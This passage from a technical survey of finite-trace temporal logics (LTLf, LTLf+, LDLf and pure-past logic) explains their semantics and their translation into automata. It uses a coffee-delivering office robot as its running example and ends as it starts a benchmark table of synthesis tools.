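The part before the main arrow is true of exactly the extended finite traces, and the part after it requires φ and its translation to agree on them. An ordinary LTL checker can run the test. The initial "not end" excludes the extension of the empty trace. The 2014 paper omits it, but without it the harmless formula "F true" would fail the test.

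An insensitive formula can still behave very differently on infinite traces that never reach an end. The formula about alternating requests and deliveries is insensitive because no finite or extended trace satisfies it, yet some traces that never reach an end do. Artale and colleagues prove that if two insensitive formulas are equivalent on infinite traces, they are also equivalent on finite ones, so some textbook reasoning is safe for insensitive formulas.

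### Testing the DECLARE patterns

A catalogue written for infinite traces inspired DECLARE's constraint patterns. De Giacomo and colleagues tested 18 of these patterns with NuSMV, a model checker for LTL, and reported that 17 were insensitive. The result was the same with and without DECLARE's assumption that exactly one task happens at each instant.

The exception was negation chain succession, which should forbid task b immediately after task a. In LTL, G(a → X not b) expresses this correctly. On a finite trace, however, "X not b" is false at the last instant, so the formula also forbids a there. The trace ⟨{a}⟩ therefore violates it, although the extended trace satisfies it. For the robot, every episode that ends with a delivery would violate G(c → X not z), even though the formula appears only to ban entering the restricted area straight after a delivery.

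Using weak next repairs the pattern, giving G(a → WX not b). "WX not b" is true at the last instant, so a may hold there. The paper prints the pattern with ≡ instead of →, but its counterexample and repair work only with →. With ≡, no extended trace could satisfy the pattern, because after the end a is false and "X not b" is true.

The extension also shows which next operator to use. Since b is false after the trace ends, "next, b" should be false at the last instant and so needs X, while "next, not b" should be true there and so needs WX.

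By this standard, two more of the printed patterns are wrong. Alternate precedence requires an a before every b, with no other b in between. The paper writes it as "(not b) W a and G(b → X((not b) W a))". The trace ⟨{a}, {b}⟩ fits this description but violates the formula, because b is true at the last instant and X requires a next instant. The extended trace satisfies the formula. Alternate succession contains the same clause and fails on the same trace, so both formulas need WX in place of X.

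That leaves 15 of the 18 patterns insensitive as printed. NuSMV may have checked slightly different formulas, since the paper's sample code for the response pattern has X F b where its table has F b. Either way, most of the patterns are insensitive, which helps explain why researchers could confuse the two readings for so long. De Giacomo and colleagues also report that nearly all descriptions of actions and their effects are insensitive, and that most PDDL 3.0 constraints need only easy adjustments.

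### Repeating the last state instead

Planning researchers have more often used another extension, in which the last state repeats forever. Bauer and Haslum trace this practice to work by Bacchus and Kabanza. This extension suits classical planning, which assumes that only the plan's actions change the world, so nothing changes after the plan ends.

Its main attraction is that every equivalence of LTL still holds, because two formulas that agree on all infinite traces also agree on those that end by repeating one state forever. "Not X φ" and "X not φ" are therefore equivalent, and the designer needs only one next operator. A few new equivalences also appear. For example, "F G(r or c)" becomes equivalent to "F G r or F G c", although in LTL a trace that alternates between r and c satisfies only the former.

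Bauer and Haslum prove that this semantics agrees with LTLf on every formula without a next operator, and Artale and colleagues prove a first-order version of the result. With next operators, the two can disagree even on a trace with one instant. The formula X c is false on ⟨{c}⟩ in LTLf because there is no next instant, but it is true under the other semantics because {c} repeats.

A larger example is "G(c → X z) and G(z → X c)". In LTLf, a delivery requires a next instant in the restricted area, which requires another delivery after it, and so on forever. So a finite trace satisfies the formula only if c and z are never true. But repeating the last state forever turns the one-instant trace ⟨{c, z}⟩ into an infinite trace that satisfies the formula.

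The table compares LTLf with both extensions without translating the formula. On infinite traces, WX means the same as X because every instant has a successor.

| Formula and trace | LTLf | {end} repeats | Last label repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| G c on ⟨{c}⟩ | true | false | true |
| G F c on ⟨{}, {c}⟩ | true | false | true |
| X c on ⟨{c}⟩ | false | false | true |
| X(not z) on ⟨{c}⟩ | false | true | true |
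| WX c on ⟨{}⟩ | true | false | false |

The better extension depends on what the propositions describe. De Giacomo and colleagues consider repeating the last state suitable for propositions about the state of the world, and their own end marker more natural for actions. If the robot stops in the restricted area, it makes sense for z to stay true. But if the episode ends as the robot hands over a cup, repeating {c} would mean that it delivers coffee at every later step. The robot's propositions include both kinds, so neither extension suits all of them.

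Both extensions also rely on an assumption about what happens after the trace, and a program monitoring a live system may have no basis for it. Bauer and Haslum describe a three-valued alternative, LTL3, in which a formula is true if every infinite continuation of the trace satisfies it, false if none does, and inconclusive otherwise. G(r → F c) is inconclusive after every finite trace, because a later delivery could settle all outstanding requests and a later request could go unanswered. A planner that required "true" would accept only plans that secure the goal whatever happens afterwards.

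### Objectives without an end

Some tasks have no natural last instant. A robot that must keep an office supplied with coffee indefinitely has to deliver it infinitely often, and no LTLf formula can state this. *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2024) gives recurrence ("infinitely often") and persistence ("from some point on, forever") as examples of properties that finite traces cannot capture. Another example is the planning environment, which responds for as long as the agent acts.

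Their logic LTLf+ builds such objectives out of LTLf formulas. It applies an LTLf formula φ to the non-empty prefixes of an infinite trace, and one of four quantifiers determines how many prefixes must satisfy φ. The last two columns give the resulting meaning for two choices of φ.

| Objective | Prefixes that satisfy φ | φ = F(c and last) | φ = G(r → F c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∃φ | at least one | F c in LTL | at some instant, no coffee is owed |
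| ∀φ | all | G c in LTL | every request coincides with a delivery |
| ∀∃φ | infinitely many | G F c in LTL | G(r → F c) in LTL |
| ∃∀φ | all but finitely many | F G c in LTL | from some instant on, no coffee is ever owed |

On finite traces, G F c and F G c both mean F(c and last). Applying the quantifiers ∀∃ and ∃∀ to this formula recovers the separate meanings of G F c and F G c, respectively. Designers can combine quantified formulas with "and", "or" and "not", and Aminof and colleagues prove that the resulting logic can express exactly what LTL can.

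The reason for using it is computational. To synthesise a strategy from an LTL formula, the standard method must make a Büchi automaton deterministic, which is notoriously difficult. LTLf+ needs only one DFA for each LTLf part, and the quantifier determines the condition on its run:

- ∃: the run reaches an accepting state at least once.
- ∀: every state after the first label is accepting.
- ∀∃: the run visits accepting states infinitely often.
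- ∃∀: the run visits non-accepting states only finitely often.

For ∀∃, the algorithm treats the DFA as a Büchi automaton. This is correct because ∀∃ requires infinitely many accepted prefixes, which is the Büchi condition. The algorithm then runs all the DFAs in parallel and combines their conditions.

Synthesis for LTLf+ is 2EXPTIME-complete, as it is for LTLf. Checking satisfiability is EXPSPACE-complete, compared with PSPACE-complete for LTL, so it may need exponential memory. The hope is that LTLf+ will still do better in practice, because algorithms for determinising finite automata perform well. *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives* (2025) applies LTLf+ to Markov decision processes.

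Aminof and colleagues proved that every LTL formula has an equivalent in LTLf+, but they gave no procedure for finding it. *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (Weinhuber, Prokop and colleagues, 2026) provides the first such procedure. It first uses an existing method to rewrite the LTL formula as a combination of simpler recurrence and persistence formulas, which can make it exponentially longer. A new translation then converts these simpler formulas into LTLf+ in linear time.

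Recurrence needs the most care to translate. In LTL, G F (r and F c) requires infinitely many requests r, each with a delivery c at the same instant or later. The obvious translation, ∀∃ F(r and F c), is wrong because it only requires infinitely many prefixes to contain such a request and its delivery. The trace ⟨{r}, {c}, {}, {}, …⟩ satisfies it with a single request, since every prefix of two or more instants contains that request and its delivery.

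Requiring the delivery to come at the end of the prefix, with F(r and F(c and last)), gives the right answer on that trace but not on ⟨{r}, {c}, {c}, {c}, …⟩, where the same request pairs with a new delivery in every longer prefix. Weinhuber and colleagues make these points with a slightly longer formula. They count a prefix only if it ends at the first instant that completes σ from some starting point. In this example, the condition amounts to F(r and ((not c) U (c and last))). Each answered request then accounts for exactly one prefix, so infinitely many counted prefixes require infinitely many answered requests.

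As with the standard method, the final deterministic automaton can be doubly exponential in the size of the original formula, but this translation lets software shrink every DFA to its smallest equivalent along the way. Weinhuber and colleagues have implemented the translation on top of SPOT, a software library for temporal logic and automata. They leave its practical use in synthesis to future work.

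## LDLf, which adds regular expressions to the logic

LDLf, or linear dynamic logic on finite traces, can express more about finite traces than LTLf can, whereas LTLf+ extends LTLf to infinite traces. De Giacomo and Vardi proposed LDLf in the 2013 paper that gave LTLf its name. Regular expressions can describe everything a finite automaton can, but they are awkward for specifications because they have no direct way to write "and" or "not". LDLf therefore puts regular expressions inside temporal operators, using the syntax of an older logic of programs. Hardware engineers had already made a similar addition to LTL in languages such as Intel's ForSpec.

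### Formulas and path expressions

The grammar has two parts, formulas and path expressions. In the version that Brafman and colleagues use, a formula is tt (always true), "not φ", "φ and ψ" or ⟨ρ⟩φ, where ρ is a path expression. A path expression matches a stretch of the trace:

| Path expression | What it matches |
|---|---|
| a propositional formula, such as "r and not z" | one label that satisfies it |
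| φ? (test) | nothing, but φ must be true at the current position |
| ρ₁ + ρ₂ (choice) | whatever ρ₁ or ρ₂ matches |
| ρ₁; ρ₂ (sequence) | a match of ρ₁, then a match of ρ₂ |
| ρ* (repetition) | zero or more matches of ρ in a row |

The formula ⟨ρ⟩φ is true at a position if some match of ρ starts there and φ is true at the position just after the match. [ρ]φ abbreviates "not ⟨ρ⟩ not φ", so it requires φ to be true just after every match of ρ that starts at the current position. Similarly, ff abbreviates "not tt", and a bare proposition such as c abbreviates ⟨c⟩tt.

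Here are three formulas about the office robot, read aloud:

- ⟨(not z)*⟩p: "after zero or more instants outside the restricted area, someone grants permission."
- ⟨r; (c + (true; c))⟩tt: "someone requests coffee now, and the robot delivers it one or two instants later."
- [true*; r]c: "after every request, the robot delivers coffee at the very next instant."

In the last formula, r matches the label with the request, so c applies to the following instant. The test r? in [true*; r?]⟨true*⟩c checks for a request without moving to the next instant, so a delivery at the same instant counts. This formula is equivalent to G(r → F c).

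### The position after the last label

Once a path expression has matched the last label, it stands at a position with no label. The formula "end", short for [true]ff, is true only there. At any earlier position, "true" matches a label and ff is false afterwards. Past the final label, "true" has nothing to match, so nothing can violate the formula. "Last", short for ⟨true⟩end, is true when exactly one label remains. On the trace ⟨{r}, {c}⟩ the two differ as follows:

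| Position | Label | end | last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | {r} | false | false |
| 1 | {c} | false | true |
| 2 | none | true | false |

A regular expression ρ translates to ⟨ρ⟩end, which requires ρ to match the whole trace. For example, ⟨r; c⟩end is true of this trace because the match stops at position 2. *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2014) already gives this translation.

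The 2013 paper had no position after the last label. It translated a regular expression ρ to ⟨ρ⟩Last, with Last true at the final instant, so the final label was left unmatched. Under its definitions, ⟨r; c⟩Last is false on the trace ⟨{r}, {c}⟩ but true on ⟨{r}, {c}, {z}⟩. *Synthesis for LTL and LDL on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2015) kept the older meaning of "last" and avoided the problem by adding a marker instant to the end of every trace.

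The extra position also affects the translation of LTLf. These are the rules in the 2020 monitoring paper by De Giacomo and colleagues, with the negations in WX and G worked out:

| LTLf | LDLf |
|---|---|
| X φ | ⟨true⟩(φ and not end) |
| WX φ | [true](φ or end) |
| F φ | ⟨true*⟩(φ and not end) |
| G φ | [true*](φ or end) |
| φ U ψ | ⟨(φ?; true)*⟩(ψ and not end) |

As in the translation of LTLf into LTL, "not end" and "or end" keep anything after the last label from affecting the result.

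An LDLf formula without these additions can mean different things in the two versions of the logic. If a request arrives at the last instant, [true*; r]c is false in the later version, like G(r → X c). In the 2013 version, the formula can still be true, like G(r → WX c), because a match that runs past the last instant doesn't count.

### The rule for "until"

The 2013 paper translated φ U ψ to ⟨φ*⟩ψ. This works when φ is propositional, because each repetition then matches one label that satisfies φ. It fails when φ is temporal, because a temporal formula is not a path expression. For example, (F c) U p requires that at every instant before permission is granted, coffee arrives then or later. The rule translates this to ⟨(⟨true*⟩c)*⟩p, which the grammar doesn't allow. Turning the inner formula into a test would make the expression legal but wrong, because a test doesn't move forward along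 the trace, so p would have to be true immediately.

The later rule combines a test with a step, giving ⟨((⟨true*⟩c)?; true)*⟩p. Each repetition checks that coffee is still to come and then moves one instant forward. For a propositional φ, "φ?; true" matches the same labels as φ, so the two rules are equivalent in that case.

### Three tasks

LTLf can't express that a trace has an even number of steps, but LDLf can, with ⟨(true; true)*⟩end. Each repetition matches two labels, so the match can stop at positions 0, 2, 4 and so on, and one of these must be the end. The same method works for the robot that must report its position at every tenth instant. The formula is [ρ*](report or end), where "report" is a proposition and ρ is a sequence of ten copies of "true".

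**A procedure with phases.** Brafman and colleagues describe a physician who repeatedly checks a patient and then updates the record. From time to time, and always at the end, the physician uploads the records to a server. In LDLf this is:

⟨((check; update)*; upload)*⟩end

They give this LTLf counterpart, a conjunction of five clauses:

- (not update) W check
- G(update → X((not update) W check))
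- G((upload and X true) → F upload)
- G(check → X update)
- G(update → X(upload or check))

The five clauses and the LDLf formula are not equivalent. The third clause is true of every trace because F includes the present, so an upload satisfies its own requirement. The other clauses allow idle instants after an upload. The trace ⟨{upload}, {}⟩ therefore satisfies all five clauses but not the LDLf formula, which cannot match an empty label. Adding a clause that requires exactly one of the three propositions to be true at each instant makes the two agree on non-empty traces.

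Brafman and colleagues correctly add that an equivalent LTLf formula may not exist if the propositions can be true together. Suppose "check" and "update" are always true and "upload" is true only at the last instant. The LDLf formula then accepts the trace only if its length is odd, which LTLf can't express. The paper's own example, in which all three propositions are always true, doesn't prove the claim, because the LDLf formula then accepts every trace, as does the LTLf formula "true".

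**A short program.** Tests make it possible to write "if" and "while" as path expressions:

- "if φ then ρ₁ else ρ₂" is (φ?; ρ₁) + ((not φ)?; ρ₂).
- "while φ do ρ" is (φ?; ρ)*; (not φ)?.

Brafman and colleagues use these abbreviations for a simplified version of GOLOG, a programming language for agents. Here is a program for the robot:

while (not p) do (if r then (true; c) else true); p; z

Until someone grants permission, the robot answers each request with a delivery at the next instant and otherwise lets one instant pass. After the permission, it enters the restricted area. Written out, the path expression is:

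((not p)?; ((r?; true; c) + ((not r)?; true)))*; p?; p; z

If ρ stands for this expression, ⟨ρ⟩end is true of ⟨{r}, {c}, {}, {p}, {z}⟩. The loop matches the request and the delivery in its first pass and the empty label in its second, and then p and z match the last two labels.

However, the formula is false of ⟨{r}, {c, p}, {z}⟩, where permission arrives together with the coffee. The loop tests for permission only at the start of each pass, and the step with permission is over before the next pass starts. A programmer would recognise this as an ordinary bug, but it is harder to see in the expanded expression.

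### Expressive power and complexity

LDLf has the same expressive power as monadic second-order logic over finite traces. Monadic second-order logic extends first-order logic, which LTLf matches, by allowing quantification over sets of instants. For example, it can express that a trace has even length by stating that some set of instants contains the first instant, omits the last, and contains exactly one of every two consecutive instants. Büchi, Elgot and Trakhtenbrot showed in the 1960s that monadic second-order logic defines exactly the regular languages, the sets of sequences that regular expressions and finite automata can describe. LDLf formulas and DFAs can therefore define the same sets of traces.

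Despite this extra power, LDLf satisfiability is PSPACE-complete, like LTLf satisfiability. It is at least as hard because LTLf translates into LDLf in linear time. To show that it is no harder, De Giacomo and Vardi collect the formulas that may need checking as a trace unfolds. For ⟨ρ₁; ρ₂⟩φ, these include ⟨ρ₁⟩⟨ρ₂⟩φ and ⟨ρ₂⟩φ. The size of the collection is linear in the size of the original formula. As with LTLf, a search can then build a trace one instant at a time and store only the formulas that the rest of the trace must satisfy, which takes little memory.

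If "and" and "not" were added directly to regular expressions, the time needed to decide whether an expression matches anything could grow faster than any fixed-height tower of exponentials. LDLf avoids this by applying "not" only to formulas, never to a path expression as a whole. Moving "not" inwards only swaps ⟨ρ⟩ with [ρ] and "and" with "or", and leaves ρ unchanged.

*Automata Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (Smith and Vardi, 2021) identifies a gap in the 2013 proof. Its example is the nested star in ⟨(c*)*⟩ff. The construction unfolds the outer star into one copy of c* followed by the whole expression again. Since c* can match the empty sequence, this leads back to the same formula at the same position, and the recursion never stops. Smith and Vardi replace path expressions with nondeterministic automata, which can be exponentially shorter, and prove that satisfiability is still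 in PSPACE. Any LDLf formula converts into their logic, so the bound holds for LDLf too. Brafman and colleagues repair the construction by instead treating a repetition that matches no label as a dead end.

### Expressiveness against readability

Smith and Vardi expect path expressions to be easy to learn because most computer scientists already know regular expressions. But experts have made mistakes with them in print. The 2013 paper gives this regular expression as equivalent to G(ψ → F φ):

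true*; (not ψ + true*; φ)

For the robot, ψ is r and φ is c. On the trace ⟨{r}, {}⟩, true* matches the request and "not r" matches the empty label, so the expression accepts a trace in which the request goes unanswered. It constrains only the final label, which must either lack r or contain c. A correct expression is:

(not ψ)* + true*; φ; (not ψ)*

Either there are no requests, or there is a delivery with no request after it. Patrizi's lecture slides in *Linear Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, which draw on De Giacomo's, no longer use the faulty expression. The 2013 paper also swaps the two sides of U in its verbal explanation, though its formal definition is correct.

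The permission rule is a subtler case. Brafman and colleagues want the robot to have permission before it enters the restricted area, and they write:

⟨((not z)*; p; (not z)*; z)*; (not z)*⟩end

This requires a new permission for every instant the robot spends in the area, so a robot that takes two instants to cross the area breaks the rule. Patrizi adds z* after z, which lets the robot stay inside, and describes the rule as requiring a new permission for each entry.

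The formula by Brafman and colleagues also behaves oddly when p and z are true together. It rejects ⟨{p, z}⟩ but accepts ⟨{p, z}, {p, z}⟩, because p matches the first label and z the second. If every label is {p, z}, it accepts exactly the traces of even length. LTLf can't express the formula, but only because of this even-length condition, which a designer wouldn't want. If p and z are never true together, LTLf can express it as "(not z) W p and G(z → WX((not z) W p))".

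LTLf formulas can also be easy to get wrong, as the physician's third clause shows. LDLf seems the better choice for procedures and cycles, where the formula follows the order of events. For standing rules such as "every request gets a delivery", LTLf is shorter and less error-prone. A designer who needs both can use the LTLf operators as abbreviations inside LDLf.

Current papers on agents mostly use LTLf. *Incremental LTLf Synthesis* (2026), which is about finding strategies for agents, describes it as widely used in AI. In reinforcement learning, *Do It for HER* (2026) and *DeepDFA* (2026) both build on it, and *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) uses a version whose truth values range from 0 to 1. Even De Giacomo and Vardi, in recent work with Aminof and colleagues, use LTLf and a logic of the past, and mention LDLf only in a footnote, as a substitute that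 would extend their results to all regular properties. LDLf is still used in logic programming, where *Computational methods for Dynamic Answer Set Programming* (2025) discusses it as a way to combine rules with procedures.

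## Turning a formula into a deterministic finite automaton

Every LTLf or LDLf formula has a DFA that accepts exactly the traces that satisfy it. An algorithm builds this DFA by working out, after each label, what the rest of the trace must satisfy. For short formulas the calculation fits on half a page, but some formulas need a DFA too large for any computer to store.

### Progression

The usual first step is to put the formula in negation normal form by moving every "not" inwards until it stands directly in front of a proposition. As it moves, "not" swaps "and" with "or", X with WX, F with G, and U with R. For example, "not G(r → F c)" becomes F(r and G(not c)), which is true if a request comes and no delivery answers it.

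Converting to negation normal form takes linear time for most formulas. The exception is "if and only if" (↔), because φ ↔ ψ becomes "(φ and ψ) or (not φ and not ψ)", which contains each side twice, and nesting repeats the doubling. *Fast Obligation Translation and Synthesis* (Duret-Lutz, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this growth by skipping the conversion and applying "not" and ↔ directly to automata.

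The second step is progression. Given the current label, let P(φ) be the formula that the rest of the trace must satisfy for φ to be true now. As before, "end" is true once no instants remain.

| Formula | P of the formula |
|---|---|
| a (a proposition) | true if a is in the label, otherwise false |
| not a | false if a is in the label, otherwise true |
| φ and ψ | P(φ) and P(ψ) |
| φ or ψ | P(φ) or P(ψ) |
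| X φ | φ and not end |
| WX φ | φ or end |
| F φ | P(φ) or F φ |
| G φ | P(φ) and G φ |
| φ U ψ | P(ψ) or (P(φ) and φ U ψ) |
| φ W ψ | P(ψ) or (P(φ) and φ W ψ) |
| φ R ψ | P(ψ) and (P(φ) or φ R ψ) |

The last five rules restate laws such as F φ ≡ φ ∨ X(F φ). The algorithm starts with the designer's formula and applies P once per label. Each formula it reaches is a state of the DFA.

The algorithm marks a state as accepting when the remaining formula would be true if the trace stopped there. With no instants left, formulas whose main operator is X, F or U are false, and those whose main operator is WX, G, W or R are true. Brafman and colleagues define progression and this test for LDLf, and the table gives the matching rules for LTLf.

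Other papers handle the end of the trace differently. In their 2015 paper on synthesis, De Giacomo and Vardi treat "last" as part of the label, then remove it by adding a state called "ended". In *Engineering an LTLf Synthesis Tool* (2025), Duret-Lutz, Zhu and colleagues attach a yes-or-no flag to each remaining formula to show whether the trace may stop there. X φ and WX φ both leave φ as the remaining formula, with the flag "no" for X and "yes" for WX.

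### The coffee rule

Let φ be G(r → F c), which is G((not r) or F c) in negation normal form. By the rule for G, P(φ) is "P((not r) or F c) and φ". There are three cases:

- If the label lacks r, "not r" becomes true, and only φ remains.
- If it contains both r and c, F c becomes true, and again only φ remains.
- If it contains r but not c, "not r" becomes false and F c stays, so "F c and φ" remains.

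The third case produces a new formula, so the algorithm progresses it too. A label with c turns F c into true and leaves φ. A label without c leaves F c in place, and if the label also contains r, φ adds a second F c. The result, "F c and F c and φ", is equivalent to "F c and φ", so the algorithm adds no third state.

| State | Remaining formula | Label has c | Label has r but not c | Label has neither | Accepting? |
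|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No request pending | φ | no request pending | request pending | no request pending | yes |
| Request pending | F c and φ | no request pending | request pending | request pending | no |

The first state is accepting because a G formula is true once no instants remain. The second is rejecting because F c is false at that point. These are the states q₀ ("nothing owed") and q₁ ("coffee owed") of the hand-drawn automaton.

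Duret-Lutz and colleagues merge two formulas whenever propositional logic alone shows they are equivalent, treating each temporal subformula as a single variable. This leaves finitely many states. An algorithm that merged only identically written formulas would keep adding copies of F c and never finish.

### The permission rule

For (not z) W p, progression gives "P(p) or (P(not z) and (not z) W p)". If the label contains p, the result is true. If the label contains z but not p, the result is false. If it contains neither, the result is the original formula.

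| State | Remaining formula | Label has p | Label has z but not p | Label has neither | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | (not z) W p | permitted | violated | waiting | yes |
| Permitted | true | permitted | permitted | permitted | yes |
| Violated | false | violated | violated | violated | no |

"Permitted" and "violated" are sink states, which the automaton cannot leave on any label. Once the robot has broken the rule, no later behaviour can make the formula true, so a monitoring program can report the violation immediately. The coffee automaton has no sink, because a delivery can always settle the outstanding requests and a new request can always arrive. Diagrams often omit a rejecting sink to save space, but the DFA still needs it, since its transition function must give a next state for every label.

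Replacing W with U keeps every transition the same but makes "waiting" rejecting, because U is false once no instants remain. If p R (not z) replaces the original formula, the only change is that the label {p, z} leads from "waiting" to "violated".

### Remembering several possibilities at once

The formula F(p and X X last) is true if someone grants permission at the third instant from the end. When p is true, the trace so far doesn't determine whether the current instant is the third from the end, so progression keeps both possibilities. If χ is the whole formula, progressing it through a label with p gives "X last or χ", and progressing it through any other label gives χ.

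An NFA treats this "or" as a choice between two transitions. In general, each state of the NFA is a set of obligations that the rest of the trace must meet together, and the NFA accepts if at least one series of choices ends in an accepting state. For χ there are four states, each with a single obligation:

- χ: the right p is still to come.
- X last: exactly two more instants must follow.
- last: exactly one more instant must follow.
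- end: no more instants may follow. This is the only accepting state.

Any label takes the NFA from "X last" to "last" and from "last" to "end". No transition leaves "end", because "end" is false if another instant follows.

The subset construction turns an NFA into a DFA by tracking every state that the NFA could be in. On the trace ⟨{p}, {p}, {}, {}⟩ it gives:

| Instant | Label | Possible NFA states | Accepting? |
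|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | {p} | χ, X last | no |
| 1 | {p} | χ, X last, last | no |
| 2 | {} | χ, last, end | yes |
| 3 | {} | χ, end | yes |

The set always contains χ, and the other three states can occur in any combination, so the DFA has 2³ = 8 states. Each DFA state records whether p was true at each of the last three instants.

No smaller DFA accepts the same traces. If two of the eight sets are different, they differ on whether p held at one of the last three instants. Appending at most two labels without p makes that instant the third from the end, and then one set accepts and the other rejects. The same argument applies to "p at the nth instant from the end", which needs n + 1 states as an NFA and 2ⁿ as a DFA. For n = 20, the NFA has 21 states and the DFA has more than a million.

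A program that follows only one episode doesn't need to build all these states. Brafman and colleagues point out that it can compute each set from the previous one and the new label, building the DFA lazily, one state per step.

### Minimisation

Progression can produce more states than necessary. For example, the contradictory formula "G(not z) and F z" stays unchanged while the robot is outside the restricted area and becomes false as soon as the robot enters. This gives two states, although both reject every possible continuation. Progression doesn't merge them because G(not z) and F z are unrelated in propositional logic.

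A minimisation algorithm merges duplicate states. It discards any unreachable states and sorts the rest into two groups, accepting and rejecting. It then splits a group whenever some label leads two of its members into different groups. When no more splits are possible, each group becomes one state. This takes polynomial time in the size of the DFA and produces the unique smallest DFA for the same set of traces.

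Minimisation also helps after combining automata. Running the coffee and permission automata in parallel gives 2 × 3 = 6 pairs of states. If the robot must obey both rules, the two pairs that contain "violated" are equivalent, so five states are enough. But if each rule has its own reward, all six are needed, because a robot that has broken the permission rule can still satisfy the coffee rule.

### The worst case

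A formula with m subformulas has 2ᵐ sets of subformulas, so its NFA has at most roughly 2ᵐ states. The subset construction makes each DFA state a set of NFA states, so the DFA can have up to about 2 to the power 2ᵐ states. Duret-Lutz and colleagues reach the same doubly exponential bound by counting the Boolean combinations of subformulas. The coffee rule needs only two states, but because it has five subformulas, the bound is 2³², about 4.3 billion.

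Some formulas really do need a doubly exponential DFA. Suppose a guard reads out door codes of n bits each, and the robot must later enter one of them. Three extra propositions describe the task. "Read" marks the instant before each code that the guard reads, "enter" marks the instant before the robot's own code, and b gives the current bit. If the robot enters exactly one code, this formula is true when that code matches one it has heard:

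F(read and M₁ and … and Mₙ)

Mᵢ requires the two codes to agree on bit i. With Xⁱ for i copies of X, it is:

(Xⁱ b and F(enter and Xⁱ b)) or (Xⁱ (not b) and F(enter and Xⁱ (not b)))

The DFA has to record which codes the guard has read. If the guard has read a code in one episode but not in another, and the robot then enters that code in both, only the first episode satisfies the formula. There are 2ⁿ codes and therefore 2 to the power 2ⁿ sets of codes, each of which needs its own state. With five-bit codes, the formula contains only 60 X's, but the smallest DFA has at least 2³² (about 4.3 billion) states.

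Doubly exponential growth seems to be rare in practice. *On the Power of Automata Minimization in Reactive Synthesis* (2020) cites evidence for this and concludes that compiling to a DFA is efficient for many formulas if the minimisation algorithm is good.

### Formulas about the past

A pure-past formula refers only to the current instant and earlier ones, and a trace satisfies the formula if it is true at the last instant. The basic operators are Y ("yesterday") and S ("since"), the past counterparts of X and U. The formula φ S ψ is true if ψ is true now or was true earlier, and φ has been true at every instant since. For example, F(p and X X last) has the shorter pure-past equivalent Y Y p.

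For pure-past formulas, the size of the DFA is at most singly exponential in the size of the formula. The truth value of each subformula depends only on the current label and on values from the previous instant. Y φ takes the previous value of φ, and φ S ψ is true if ψ is true now, or if φ is true now and φ S ψ was true at the previous instant. A state therefore stores one truth value per subformula, so a formula with m subformulas needs at most about 2ᵐ states. Y Y p has three subformulas (itself, Y p and p), which give the eight states found above.

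LTLf has the same property in the opposite direction, since evaluating a formula backwards from the last instant requires only the current label and the values one instant later. An automaton that read traces backwards would need only a single-exponential number of states. *First-Order vs. Second-Order Encodings for LTLf-to-Automata Translation* (2019) proves that replacing X and U with Y and S gives a formula satisfied by exactly the reversals of the traces that satisfy the original. The single-exponential bound in *Pure-Past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, Di Stasio and colleagues, 2020) relies on this kind of reversal.

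To benefit, the designer has to write the formula about the past from the start, because translating between the two forms can make it exponentially larger. The two logics can express the same properties, as *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives* notes, so some pure-past formula describes the door-code task. But a pure-past formula with m subformulas gives a DFA of only about 2ᵐ states, and the task needs 2 to the power 2ⁿ states, so the formula must have at least 2ⁿ subformulas. An obvious candidate has one clause for every possible code.

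Which form is easier to read depends on the task. In the table, O φ means that φ is true now or was true at some earlier instant, and H φ means that φ has been true at every instant so far.

| Task | LTLf | Pure past |
|---|---|---|
| Every request gets a delivery | G(r → F c) | not ((not c) S (r and not c)) |
| No entry before permission | (not z) W p | H(z → O p) |
| The episode ends with a delivery that someone requested | F(r and F(c and last)) | c and O r |

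The coffee rule requires a future response to a request, and its past version is awkward: "it is not the case that a request has gone unanswered since it came". The permission rule concerns a precondition, and the past formula H(z → O p) is arguably clearer than the version with W. Past operators also suit rewards for something that has just happened, which may be why Bacchus and colleagues chose them in 1996.

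### Translation tools

A translation tool has to handle a large number of labels as well as states. With k propositions, each state needs a next state for each of 2ᵏ labels, so an explicit table for twenty propositions would have over a million entries per state. Duret-Lutz and colleagues remark that this exponential growth in labels always happens, whereas the doubly exponential growth in states happens only in the worst case.

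MONA, a program that translates logical formulas into automata, reduces the problem with multi-terminal binary decision diagrams. Such a diagram tests one proposition at a time, and each path through it ends at a next state. In the coffee automaton, the diagram for "no request pending" first tests r. If r is false, the state stays the same. If r is true, the diagram tests c, and the next state is "no request pending" if c is true and "request pending" if not. The diagram for "request pending" is the same test of c, so the two states can share it, and two tests replace 32 table entries.

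*Symbolic LTLf Synthesis* (2017) introduced Syft, the first LTLf synthesis tool. Syft translates the formula into first-order logic, then uses MONA to construct the DFA. The Python package LTLf2DFA also uses MONA. According to Duret-Lutz and colleagues, Syft showed that constructing the DFA was the main bottleneck in synthesis, and later tools have tried several ways to avoid it.

Compositional tools build small automata for parts of the formula, minimise them and then combine them. Lisa splits the formula only at its outermost "and"s, while Lydia splits it at every operator. Lisa switches from explicit automata to a symbolic representation once the automata grow past a threshold. *Hybrid Compositional Reasoning for Reactive Synthesis from Finite-Horizon Specifications* (2019) explains that the best threshold depends on how much minimisation shrinks the automata. Minimisation shrinks some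 only two- or threefold, but those for the game of Nim by orders of magnitude.

On-the-fly tools such as Cynthia and Nike use progression to build states only as needed. In synthesis, they can stop as soon as they find a winning strategy, perhaps with most of the DFA still unbuilt, whereas a compositional tool has to build the whole DFA before it can look for one.

The Spot library combines progression with decision diagrams. It computes a diagram for each subformula and joins the diagrams using the formula's own "and" and "or" operators. The leaves of the final diagram are the remaining formulas, so one calculation covers every label. Duret-Lutz and colleagues released this method in two programs, ltlf2dfa for translation and ltlfsynt for synthesis. ltlfsynt won its track of the 2025 Synthesis Competition, according to the talk *Reactive Synthesis using MTBDDs* by Duret-Lutz, Fried and colleagues.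 *On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* (2026) extends the method to agents that cannot observe every proposition.

### Benchmark results

Duret-Lutz and colleagues compared the tools on 1,397 specifications from the Synthesis Competition. For each specification, a tool had 15 minutes and 4 GB of memory to decide whether a winning strategy exists.

| Tool | Approach | Solved, of 1,397 |
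|---|---|---|
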